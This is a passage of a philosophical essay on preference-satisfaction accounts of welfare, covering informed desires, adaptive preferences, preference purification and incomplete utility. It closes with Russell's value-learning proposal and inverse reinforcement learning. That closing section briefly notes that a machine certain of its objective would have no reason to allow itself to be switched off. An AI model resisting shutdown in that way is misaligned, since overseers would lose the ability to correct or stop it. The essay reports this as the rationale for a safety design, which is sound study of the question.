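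Adding up satisfied preferences leads to a different problem, which Parfit also raised. In his example, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which he will supply free for life. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful. If you live for another 30 years, you will satisfy nearly 11,000 strong desires you would not otherwise have had, so the sum implies that he has done you a great favour. Few people would accept the offer. We could explain why by going back to your preference between whole lives, since you would probably prefer the life without the drug. But then Overvold's argument applies again.

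A person can also have fewer frustrated desires by wanting less. Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen worried about people who have been poor for so long that they no longer want what they can't have. He cited a survey made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which many widowers complained of poor health but hardly any widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in rural India who did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme reached them. Philosophers call preferences that have shrunk in this way adaptive. If a woman wants schooling and can't get it, the unrestricted account counts the frustrated desire against her welfare. It therefore implies that she becomes better off if she stops wanting schooling,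 even though she still can't get it.

### Preferences about one's own life

Overvold's remedy was to count only desires for things that can't be the case at a given time unless the person who wants them exists at that time. The stranger could recover whether or not you were alive, so your desire for his recovery doesn't count. The same rule excludes the nurse's desire for the results of her gift, and every desire about what happens after one's death.

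The rule does not remove her reason for working the shift, because she wanted to keep her promise and has to exist to keep it. The rule therefore excludes sacrifices made for a distant result but can include those made on principle. It also excludes too much. Heathwood points out that some people care as much about their team's winning as about anything in their own lives, and it seems wrong to say that they gain nothing when it wins.

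Other philosophers have excluded some desires because of their motive. Sidgwick considered only what a man desires "for himself—not benevolently for others", and Harriet Baber excludes preferences that come from feelings of moral obligation. Baber's rule removes the shift. But a devoted parent surely gains something when her child does well, and someone who has given years to a just cause may also gain something when it succeeds.

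Heathwood prefers to deal with the stranger by requiring that you be aware that your preference is satisfied. On his view, you gain nothing from the stranger's recovery if you never hear about it, but you gain something if you do. The fan also gains when she sees her team win. But his view also implies that a man whose wife hides an affair from him is no worse off for it if he never finds out and it affects nothing else he cares about. Many people would say that she has still harmed him.

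### Preferences we would have if we knew more

A woman wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that she has developed an allergy to cherries. Preference-satisfaction accounts usually handle such cases by counting only the preferences she would have if she knew the facts. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 keeping only the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. If she fully took in what the pie would do to her, she would probably stop wanting it.

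Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, argues that we don't need this filter. Eating the pie is good for her in one respect, because she wants it, but it makes her ill, which frustrates many of her other desires. If her desire for the pie has a strength of 5 and the desires the illness frustrates have a combined strength of 20, she ends up 15 worse off. This explains why eating the pie is bad for her without our having to guess what she would want if she knew more, but it works only if she has enough other desires for the illness to frustrate.

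Murphy (1999) also questions whether the account needs hypothetical desires. He distinguishes ignoring an actual desire because the person would lose it if she knew more from counting a desire that she would have only if she knew more. James Griffin's example of caviar shows why the second is harder to defend. A man who has not acquired the taste for caviar might want it if he knew all about it, but giving him some now would do him no favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* concludes that anyone who thinks the caviar would benefit him holds an objective list theory, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. His hypothetical desire would then only help us find out what is on the list.

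Peter Railton answered this problem by asking what an informed version of you would want for you as you are. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids, whatever the informed Lonnie felt like drinking himself. Similarly, Griffin's informed self might love caviar but not want his actual self to have to eat it.

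However, this adviser might find your ignorance so pathetic that he wishes you ill, or thinks you should eat the caviar anyway. We could require him to be benevolent, but a benevolent adviser is someone who wants what is good for you. As Heathwood notes, what is good for you would then be what someone who wants what is good for you would want you to have.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that the adviser could do the job. To compare the lives open to you, he would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out in 1994 that if he lived them one after another, the earlier lives would change his experience of the later ones, so he couldn't find out what it is like to have known only one way of life. Even if he forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end, he may have valued different things in each, and it isn't clear why the values he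 ends up with should settle the comparison. Rosati added in 1995 that anyone who had absorbed so much would be a very different person from you, so you might have no reason to accept what he wants as a guide to your good.

We could drop the requirement of complete information and ask what a person would want if she knew somewhat more. This is a sensible way to give advice, but it doesn't specify how much more she should know or in what order she should learn it. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, thinks different procedures may lead to significantly different preferences, though he would still choose a plausible procedure over none.

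Many doubtful preferences also persist when people are well informed. A nurse knows better than most people what cigarettes do, and she still wants them. Learning what gardening is like may change the mind of a young man who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he can't imagine working as a gardener. But the woman who gave up hope of schooling may already know exactly what school is like and no longer care.

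### Malicious wants and wants without appeal

Harsanyi held that what is good for a person ultimately depends only on her own wants and preferences. He meant the preferences she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. When he added up the utilities of different people, he left out antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy and malice. He excluded them on moral grounds, because he thought utilitarians act from goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards a sadist does not require us to help him hurt people.

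Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi meant that the sadist gains nothing from getting what he wants or that his gain should not count when we decide what to do. The moral argument supports only the second claim. A sadist who gets what he wants may be doing very well, and that may be part of what we resent. So this filter belongs in a theory of how to treat people and isn't needed in a theory of what is good for each person.

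Heathwood's own filter depends on an ambiguity in "want". In an example he takes from Justin Gosling, Gosling has been working all morning and longs to walk in the country when he hears that a friend is badly depressed. Gosling goes to see the friend with a sinking heart. He wants to go in the sense that he chooses to, but in another sense he does not want to at all, because nothing about the visit appeals to him. Heathwood thinks that only desires in which something genuinely attracts us, like Gosling's desire for the walk, affect how well our lives go.

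This excludes the nurse's shift, because she dreaded it. It also helps explain when people benefit. Suppose a smoker spends a month quitting. At every moment he prefers on balance not to smoke, and he doesn't, so a theory that goes by what he chooses implies that he had a good month. He would call it miserable. Heathwood can agree, since the man spent the month going without what attracted him, and any benefit from quitting comes later.

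The nurse benefits from a cigarette if she looks forward to it and enjoys it, but not if she only finds herself lighting one. She benefits even though she would rather not have the desire, but the damage to her health may well outweigh the benefit. Heathwood accepts the same conclusion about Parfit's drug. He thinks that if the daily dose really appealed to you and had no bad effects, it would be like a new hobby someone had introduced you to. That seems right, although the drug no longer sounds much like an addiction.

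One might object that the filter excludes too much. Heathwood denies that winning a game of chess would be good for a being that pursues its goals efficiently but is never attracted to anything. He suspects that people who disagree are thinking of someone like Spock in *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. His answer is plausible, but it makes his view very different from the economists', because such a being could have a complete and transitive ranking and maximise its utility perfectly. It also means that we can't infer what is good for people from what they choose.

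If a preference counts whenever a person finds its object attractive, then a preference for another person's pain can count. So can the modest wants of a woman who has come to love a life with few opportunities.

### Choices made under suspect conditions

Many economists would rather keep choices as their evidence and discard the unreliable ones. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one such proposal, by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Since the position of the food shouldn't matter, we can't tell from her choices which is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding the choices she made when something impaired her ability to attend to information, to process it or to carry out her plans.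 If she was distracted whenever the cake was at the front, only her choices of fruit remain, and we can rank fruit above cake.

This rule might exclude the choices the nurse makes while craving a cigarette, but we would first have to show that craving impairs her. If she lights up before she notices what she is doing, we can show this without deciding whether smoking is good for her. But if our only evidence is that she smoked although it was bad for her, we have already assumed something about her good, which we were supposed to infer from her remaining choices.

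The proposal belongs to behavioural welfare economics, whose supporters try to measure people's welfare even though their choices vary with apparently irrelevant conditions. Most of them treat the variation as a mistake and try to work out what people would have chosen without it, which Hausman calls purifying preferences. Some economists do this with a formula. Han Bleichrodt and his colleagues considered a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. They proposed fitting prospect theory to choices the patient had made in an earlier survey, then replacing the weights in the fitted formula with the true probabilities. In a simple version, a patient who gives small chances too much weight might take a 10 per cent chance of £100 over a certain £20. After the correction the gamble is worth £10, so the doctor would take the £20 for her.

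Infante and colleagues object that this method assumes a rational agent inside the person, who has complete and consistent preferences but can't always act on them because human psychology interferes. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still be unable to say which is better, all things considered. If he then follows his inclination and takes what is at the front, it is hard to say what error he has made. If he needed a ranking to be rational, he might have to invent one, and we could not discover it by studying Joe.

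This is convincing when a person's reasons don't settle the matter, though sometimes they do. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays too much for electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, since she would rather pay less for the same thing. In another of their examples, there is no such preference to appeal to. Students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at about $3, while students who already had the mug wanted about $7 to give it up. Both groups could leave with exactly the same things, but that doesn't show whether $3 is too low or $7 too high.

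*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a reply to this critique, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids assuming that Joe has an inner agent who already reasons perfectly. But a student could make her attitudes to the mug fit together at $3, $7 or any price in between, so we still wouldn't know which price to use.

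### Do the filters presuppose what is good?

Philips thinks that anyone who excludes some preferences from a person's good has already given up the preference-satisfaction account. He argues that we exclude preferences based on false beliefs or weak imagination because we think they are badly aimed, and that a preference can be badly aimed only if some things are better to aim at than others. He concludes that we rationally prefer things because they are good for us, not the other way round.

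The cherry pie example doesn't establish this, because the woman who wants the pie also wants not to be ill, so we can explain her mistake by comparing two of her own preferences. Philips has a better example, a severely depressed person who wants only to stay in bed and be left alone, and doesn't care about her health or happiness. If we think she would be better off walking in the woods, we may not be able to point to anything she wants that staying in bed frustrates.

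A filter is formal if we can apply it without judging what is worth having, and substantive if we can't. Overvold's is formal, because we only have to look at what a desire is about. Brandt's and Heathwood's are also formal, because which desires would survive learning the facts and which things attract someone are psychological questions, even if they are hard to answer. The benevolent adviser is a substantive filter, because we can't know what he would want for you without knowing what is good for you. Bernheim and Rangel's filter is formal as long as we can identify impairments without judging whether the choices were bad.

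Substantive filters make the account circular if it is meant to tell us what a person's good consists in. Formal filters avoid this, but Philips could reply that we chose them because of what we already thought was good for people. We adopted Overvold's rule, for instance, because it seemed obvious that the stranger's recovery does nothing for you. I don't think this reply is enough, because every theory of welfare has to be tested against our judgments about cases. People could tell water from other liquids long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, but that doesn't make being water something more than being H₂O. A preference theorist can likewise use judgments about welfare to find the right filter, and still claim that welfare is just the satisfaction of the preferences that pass it. She can't use this defence if she keeps adding exceptions whenever her filter lets through a preference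 for something that seems bad.

We can justify at least one exception on grounds of consistency alone, without judging what is good. Suppose a man hates himself so much that he wants only to be badly off. If he is badly off, he has everything he wants, so the unrestricted account implies that he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so it implies that he is. We could avoid this contradiction by excluding desires about one's own level of welfare.

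Most of the difficult cases are different. John Rawls imagined a talented person who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The desire is about his own life, he may know all his alternatives, and counting attracts him, so the desire passes the formal filters. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that satisfying such a desire contributes to a person's welfare, as long as he can describe its object in a way that makes clear to others what attracts him. This condition is formal if any sincere description will do, but substantive if others have to agree that grass is worth counting. A preference theorist who wants to use only formal filters should probably accept that the grass-counter is doing well, and many people will find that less strange than the claim that you benefit from the stranger's recovery.

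### Preferences as evidence

Hausman accepts that we need some idea of what is good for people before we can say which preferences to trust. As Infante and colleagues report, he denies that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, even when they are rational and well informed. He thinks preferences are often good *evidence* of welfare, because people usually care about their own interests and know a good deal about them. Their preferences are reliable evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and free of distortions such as inattention, addiction or a bias towards leaving things as they are.

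On this view, choosing a filter by asking what makes preferences reliable is no more circular than discarding readings from a broken thermometer. We would learn little about the nurse's good from any of her three choices. She was thinking of her promise when she worked the shift and of other people when she made the gift, and addiction distorted her choice of the cigarettes. We would learn more from how she chooses a flat or a holiday.

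Infante and colleagues doubt that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking, so purified preferences may not rank every pair of options. They later acknowledged, in *On the Econ within* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse behavioural welfare economics. Gaps in the ranking are also less of a problem for someone who treats preferences as evidence, since one option can be better for a person even when the evidence doesn't show which. The bigger problem is that Hausman's view isn't a preference-satisfaction account. To say what preferences are evidence of, we need another account of welfare, or at least enough ordinary knowledge of what is good for people that we can manage without such an account.

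### Preferences about preferences

A preference theorist who doesn't want to follow Hausman can look for a standard among the person's own preferences. One option is to leave out every preference that the person would rather not have. The nurse would prefer not to want cigarettes, so this filter excludes her desire to smoke on her authority, not ours. It also excludes the craving for Parfit's drug in anyone who would rather not have that craving. Tomasik expects that most people who want something without liking it would prefer not to want it, so the filter could settle many cases.

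Heathwood objects that animals and some people who live in the moment have no preferences about their preferences, but their lives can still go well. This is a good objection to counting only the preferences that someone wants to have. It does not affect a view that excludes only the preferences someone wants to be rid of, because a dog has none of those, so everything it wants would count.

Parfit preferred to appeal to what he called global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. On this version, as Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains, addiction is bad for someone because she doesn't want an addicted life. *Life satisfaction theories* argues that this is the only account on which you decide what makes your life go well. If we add up satisfied desires instead, each one benefits you whatever you think of it. The global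 account is therefore attractive to anyone who turned to preferences because they wanted each person to be the authority on her own good, though the essay goes on to reject it as implausible.

The filter doesn't exclude the shift or the gift, because the nurse is glad that she cares about keeping promises and about distant causes. We would need another filter to remove them. People can also be wrong about which of their desires to disown. Suppose a man's family taught him to despise his love of music, and he wishes he could be rid of it. The filter removes his love of music, which may be the best thing in his life, and keeps his shame. We could ask whether he approves of the shame too, but he may well, and then we could ask the same about that approval.

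We could say that his shame should overrule his love of music because the shame expresses his considered view of what is worth wanting. But that view may be false, in which case we need a reason to follow it that doesn't depend on its truth. Respect for his independence may be such a reason, and it is a strong one if we are deciding whether to interfere with him, but it doesn't show that he is better off without music.

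Adaptive preferences are the hardest for this filter to remove. The woman who gave up hope of schooling may be glad that she no longer wants it, and may think that ambition would have made her unhappy. Elster distinguished people who deliberately change what they want from those whose preferences adjust without their noticing, and we could exclude the second kind of preference. But suppose a painter goes blind and slowly, without deciding to, comes to care less about painting and more about music. Her new preference adapted to what she could have, yet she surely gains when she satisfies it. The difference may be that nobody could restore the painter's sight, whereas somebody could have opened a school. But that matters for the first woman's welfare only if schooling would have been good for her, and none of her current preferences implies that it would.

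## Whether one scale can hold different kinds of value

Once a preference theorist has settled which preferences count, she still has to rank the options by them. If she uses a utility function, she gives each option a single number. The woman with job offers in Oslo and Lima might expect a better career in Oslo and closer friendships in Lima, and the function puts both lives on one scale. Critics complained that Bentham treated all goods as amounts of pleasure. The preference theorist doesn't claim that all goods are amounts of one thing, but one might suspect that the complaint still applies to her because she keeps the single scale.

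### A scale without a substance

Value monists believe there is only one ultimate value. Pluralists believe there are several, which we can't reduce to one another or to some further value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Elinor Mason points out that someone can be a monist about the foundations and still recognise many values in everyday choices. For example, a hedonist can agree that music and friendship are good, as long as she thinks they are good because of the pleasure they give.

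A preference-satisfaction account seems to have the same structure. Mason imagines someone who wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge. On this account, they are valuable only because she wants them. But she wants a doughnut because of what doughnuts are like, not as a means to satisfying a desire, so the account doesn't imply that the three things share an ingredient that she ultimately wants. To that extent, it avoids the complaint against Bentham.

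The preference account also explains regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that we can reasonably regret giving up the worse of two options, which would be odd if the better one just contained more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka replied on behalf of monists that if you give ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another, you can still be sorry that the second person got none. A preference theorist has an easier answer. If the woman goes to Oslo, she still wants to live near her friends, and her success at work doesn't satisfy that desire.

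James Griffin, who thought that a person's well-being consists in the fulfilment of her informed desires, argued in 1986 that we can have a "super-scale" without a "super-value". That is, we can rank different kinds of value on one scale without treating them as amounts of a single value. We compare two lives by considering what each is like, and we put the one we judge to be worth more higher on the scale. The quantities are derived from this ranking. Similarly, decathlon points put running and throwing on one scale, though nobody thinks that a fast sprint and a long throw contain different amounts of one substance. Officials publish the decathlon's conversion tables, but each of us has to work out our own for comparing lives.

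Griffin's scale can also represent comparisons that Edgeworth's sum can't. Griffin thought he might want a certain amount of one good more than any amount of another, as Mill's judges did with the higher pleasures, even if further amounts of the second good never became less valuable. We can give that amount of the first good the number 1 and n units of the second the number n/(n + 1), which rises with every unit but never reaches 1. The numbers record only the order, so the shrinking steps don't mean that later units matter less.

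Mason asks whether Griffin's view contains one value or many. Griffin calls his scale "worth to one's life". Mason argues that if this worth is what makes everything on the scale valuable, Griffin is a sophisticated monist. If it isn't, she finds it hard to see what this worth could be. She also suspects that any limit on which desires count brings in another value. Griffin saw this danger and wrote that desire accounts may become plausible only by "ceasing to be desire accounts". He replied that we can't separate wanting something from understanding what is good about it. When we see something as an accomplishment, we already want it, so neither the desire nor the understanding comes first.

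Mason's suspicion is right about substantive filters, which require us to judge what is worth having. It seems wrong about a formal filter, such as a requirement that the person know the facts, since that needn't add knowledge to the list of things that are good for her. Griffin's own answer does suggest that he was a pluralist, because on that answer, the features of the things we want help make them valuable. But we can answer the complaint about uniformity on either reading of Griffin, because a single ranking doesn't require a single kind of value. A utility function does require the person's preferences to be complete, and different kinds of goods may make that condition hard to meet.

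### Love, respect and trade-offs

Elizabeth Anderson objects to the single scale because goods differ in how we ought to value them. A parent who loves two children doesn't care about an "aggregate child collective" whose total value she tries to increase. If she did, she could sacrifice one child for a large enough gain to the other. Anderson thinks we can choose rationally between such goods by giving "each good its due", without ranking them on a common scale. Christine Swanton similarly argues that we can't tell from how much value something has whether to pursue, respect or love it.

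The natural reply is that people make trade-offs between such goods all the time. A parent with one free evening and two school plays goes to one of them. Some people move abroad for work knowing that they will see less of their friends, and others turn down a promotion in order to stay. Stocker, himself a pluralist, describes how someone might choose between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy by asking which would make for a more pleasing day. Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two goods are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, but they are still comparable if we can rank them.

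This reply shows that people can compare some goods they value differently, but not that they can rank every pair of options. The parent who chooses one play need not think it was worth more than the other. An economist who defines preferences by choices would still record a preference for the play she chose.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers who believe in incomparability often argue for it by considering what happens when one option improves slightly. Suppose the woman has thought hard about both jobs and judges that neither is better for her. The firm in Oslo then offers her slightly more interesting work. The new offer is clearly better than the old one, but she still doesn't think it is better than the job in Lima.

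1. Oslo is neither better nor worse than Lima.
2. The improved Oslo offer is better than the original one.
3. If the original offer and Lima were equally good, anything better than the original offer would be better than Lima.
4. The improved offer is not better than Lima.
5. So the original offer and Lima are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

By contrast, adding a penny to one of two £10 notes makes it the better prize, because they were exactly equal before. Someone who can't tell which of two jars of coins holds more may be just as unsure after a coin is added to one, although one jar does hold more. A critic can say that one job is likewise better and the woman doesn't know which. This is a good reply for someone who thinks that a job's value is independent of her attitudes. A preference theorist can use it only if the woman has a preference that she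 hasn't discovered, or would form one if she knew more, and there may be no such preference.

One might also say that it is vague how much her career matters, so there is no definite answer to whether Oslo is better. Chang accepts that neither job is better and that they are not equal, but she regards them as "on a par", which she considers another way of being comparable. These proposals explain the case differently, but none of them gives the preference theorist the complete ranking that a utility function requires.

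### Several utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, had doubts about completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote their remark that it is "very dubious" whether this idealisation is appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard people should meet.

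Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory that doesn't assume every pair of options can be ranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed how to represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. It is better if at least one function also gives it a higher number. If one function gives the first option a higher number and another gives the second a higher number, the two options are unranked.

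Suppose we score the woman's options from 0 to 10 for career and for friendship. Oslo is A (8, 3), Lima is B (5, 6) and the improved Oslo offer is A⁺ (8.5, 3). She also has an offer in Quito, C (4, 5).

| Pair | Career | Friendship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁺ and A | A⁺ higher | equal | A⁺ is better |
| B and C | B higher | B higher | B is better |
| A and B | A higher | B higher | not ranked |
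| A⁺ and B | A⁺ higher | B higher | not ranked |
| A and C | A higher | C higher | not ranked |
| A⁺ and C | A⁺ higher | C higher | not ranked |

The example fits the small-improvement argument because A⁺ is better than A, but neither is ranked against B. If we added the two scores, A and B would tie at 11, and A⁺ would rank above B with 11.5.

Adding the scores gives us a single function that respects every ranking the person does have, which is what Aumann was looking for. It correctly puts A⁺ above A and B above C. But it also puts A⁺ above B, and we can't tell from the totals which comparisons she made and which we added. This criticism of Aumann's approach appears in a 2002 manuscript signed with the pseudonym Manolo Sr., which has the same title and abstract as the paper by Dubra and colleagues. We need the whole set of functions to recover the gaps in her ranking.

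The theory still has content when we apply it to gambles. Dubra and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of prizes, a person has such a set if her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition. Suppose the two scores are utilities of this kind. A gamble that gives A with a one in four chance and B otherwise has an expected career score of ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 5 = 5.75 and an expected friendship score of ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 6 = 5.25. Both are higher than C's scores, so she should prefer the gamble to C, even though she might end up with A, which she doesn't rank against C. If the chance of A were above one in three, the expected friendship score would fall below 5 and the theory would no longer rank the gamble above C.

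The theorem doesn't explain why someone has several utility functions. They might represent different values, but *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes them as the tastes or attitudes to risk that a person thinks she might have in future. The functions could also belong to different members of a group that makes decisions together. So a pluralist can use this mathematics, but not to prove that pluralism is true.

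### What the extra dimensions cost

The woman has to take one of the jobs, and the theory rules out only A when A⁺ is available and C when B is. If all four offers are open, A⁺ and B remain. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) mentions a model in which people keep what they already have whenever they can't rank the alternatives. Joseph Raz thought that reasons often only make several options eligible, and that we then just choose one. Mason objects that this is like plumping for an option, which seems a poor way to make a moral choice, though it may be the only way left to choose between two good jobs.

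Plumping more than once can leave her worse off. She might give up A⁺ for B, and later give up B for A. She doesn't rank the two options in either exchange, but she ends up with A, which is worse than A⁺. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than something she has already given up. Whether she should trade B for A then depends on whether she gave up A⁺ to get B, just as Maurice's choice depended on what he had turned down.

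We can fill some gaps by limiting how much weight one score can have relative to the other. Let w be the weight she gives to her career and 1 − w the weight she gives to friendship, so that the value of A is 8w + 3(1 − w). She may not know w exactly but may be sure that it lies within a certain range. We then rank one option above another only if it does at least as well for every weight in the range, and better for some.

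| Weight on career | Pairs settled, out of 6 | Pairs not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 2 | A and B, A⁺ and B, A and C, A⁺ and C |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | A and B, A⁺ and B |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 5 | A and B |
| Exactly 0.5 | 6 (A and B are equal) | None |

A wider range leaves more pairs of options unranked, so the theory permits more behaviour. It can even permit the Allais choices, which no single utility function fits. Suppose a person has two functions, both of which give nothing a utility of 0 and a million a utility of 1, while five million is worth 1.05 on one and 1.2 on the other. The first function favours the safer option in both choices, and the second favours the riskier one in both. Because the functions disagree, neither pair of options is ranked, and she may take the certain million in the first choice and try for the five million in the second. She would still conflict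 with the theory if she said that she definitely *prefers* the option she took each time, but we can't learn that from her choices.

If we put no limit on the functions, some set of them will fit any transitive ranking, however many gaps it has. In *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015) attribute this result to Evren and Ok's *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (2011), which calls the requirements for such a representation "surprisingly weak". We can construct the set by making one function for each option x, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as x and 0 to the rest. If y is at least as good as z, transitivity guarantees that y gets a 1 whenever z does. If y is not at least as good as z, the function for z gives z a 1 and y a 0. The construction works even for a person who ranks nothing above anything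 else, and no choice such a person makes can count against the theory.

Limiting the number of functions restores some content. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives an example of six options that need three functions. We can picture them as an apple, some bread, some cheese and the three pairs of these foods, for a person who prefers each pair to either food in it and ranks nothing else. Three functions are enough, one for each food. Two are not. For each food, some function has to put it above the pair that leaves it out, since otherwise that pair would count as at least as good. There are three foods, so with only two functions, one of them has to do this for two foods, say bread and cheese. That function would then have to satisfy

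u(bread) > u(apple and cheese) ≥ u(cheese) > u(apple and bread) ≥ u(bread),

which is impossible. A theory on which only two things matter to people therefore excludes this person, and a theory with three does not. So the dilemma comes back as a matter of degree. Each added dimension lets us describe people whom a single scale misdescribes, but it usually leaves more of their choices unsettled.

### Was Bentham's utility a single quantity?

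The economist Tom Warke argues in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* (2000) that Bentham and Mill already took happiness to be "irreducibly multi-dimensional", with a separate dimension for each type of pleasure and pain. On his reading, an act produces a dose of each type, and each dose combines Bentham's factors of duration, certainty and nearness. A person's utility is an index of these doses, weighted by how intensely she responds to each, much as a price index combines the prices of different goods. Warke admits that this notation is his own.

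In his example, two friends, Ben and Geri, are choosing between exhibitions of photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe and Ansel Adams. The Mapplethorpe exhibition offers 12 units of visual pleasure, 6 of friendship and 8 of pain at impiety. The Adams exhibition offers 6, 6 and 0. Ben's weights are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, so Mapplethorpe is worth 3.6 + 7.2 − 4 = 6.8 to him and Adams 1.8 + 7.2 = 9. Geri doesn't mind impiety. Her weights are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so Mapplethorpe is worth 7.2 to her and Adams 6. If they go together and each counts equally, Adams has the higher total, 15 to 14.

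This is still a theory with one scale if Ben's weights are exact, because we can then calculate how much visual pleasure makes up for a given amount of impiety and express his happiness as a single number. Warke's reading is also compatible with the sum for the concert and the headache, which weighted time by intensity. The dimensions become irreducible only if the weights are imprecise. Warke has some evidence that they are, because Bentham wrote that intensity was "not susceptible of precise expression". If Ben can't say whether his weight for impiety is −0.2 or −0.5, Mapplethorpe could be worth 9.2 or 6.8 to him, so we can't rank it against Adams, which is worth 9.

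Warke also quotes Mill's remark that people don't desire music or health as a means to "a collective something termed happiness". The remark supports the view that people want different things for their own sake, but it doesn't show that Mill thought those things impossible to compare. Griffin would have agreed with the remark and still kept his scale. The case for imprecision is therefore stronger for Bentham than for Mill, and it doesn't extend to Edgeworth, who wanted a single unit for every pleasure.

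In the usual history, utility began as one narrow quantity and grew to include whatever people prefer. If Warke is right about Bentham, economists also narrowed it, because they replaced a loose index of many pleasures with a complete ranking. That would make the classical theory less uniform than its critics supposed. But every dimension in Warke's reconstruction is a kind of pleasure or pain, so it doesn't explain the choice of the students who would take the practical career even though they expect to be less happy in it.

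## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

A utility function, or a set of them, represents preferences we already know someone has. A machine meant to act on a person's preferences must first find out what they are. Few people could write theirs down, and a short list could do harm, because a capable machine might sacrifice whatever the list left out. Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value and act on it. Much of the research starts from what people do.

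### Russell's proposal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known case for this approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, so the nurse's gift to a distant cause and her concern for keeping promises both count. He wants the machine to be uncertain about these preferences for safety, because a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to let anyone switch it off. If it is unsure and the nurse reaches for the switch, it can take this as evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want.

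Like the economists, Russell avoids the uniformity objection by leaving open what people care about. But a machine told to satisfy people's preferences has no guidance until it knows what those preferences are, so it has to infer them from what people do.

### From actions to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program a reward function, and the program learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the method in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

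The learning program starts with the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her, how each action changes her situation, and a planner, which is the rule that turns her reward function into actions. Ng and Russell assumed a perfectly rational planner, which picks the actions with the highest total reward, giving later rewards less weight. The program then finds the reward functions that would have led this planner to do what she did.

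Suppose the nurse can spend her break in the canteen, one minute away, or in the garden, two minutes away, and that each minute's delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. She goes to the garden. If she is rational, 0.81 times the garden's reward is at least 0.9 times the canteen's, so the garden is worth at least 1.11 times as much to her, assuming both rewards have positive value. We can infer this minimum ratio from her choice, but not the exact value of either reward.

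A reward of zero for both places also satisfies the inequality. If nothing is worth anything to the nurse, going to the garden is as good as any other choice. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so that function always fits. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, from the functions that fit, one that makes the person's actions much better than the alternatives while keeping the rewards small and mostly zero. These rules are sensible, but we didn't learn from the nurse's walk that she cares about only a few things.

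The method can be very useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The model's recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers mostly know where they are going and want to get there without much trouble, so assuming they are roughly rational causes little error.

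A designer who only wants to imitate good driving needn't care whether the reward function is the driver's own. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish this use from trying to find out what a person really wants, which requires the right reward function. Russell's proposal depends on finding out what people really want.

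### Four explanations of one cigarette

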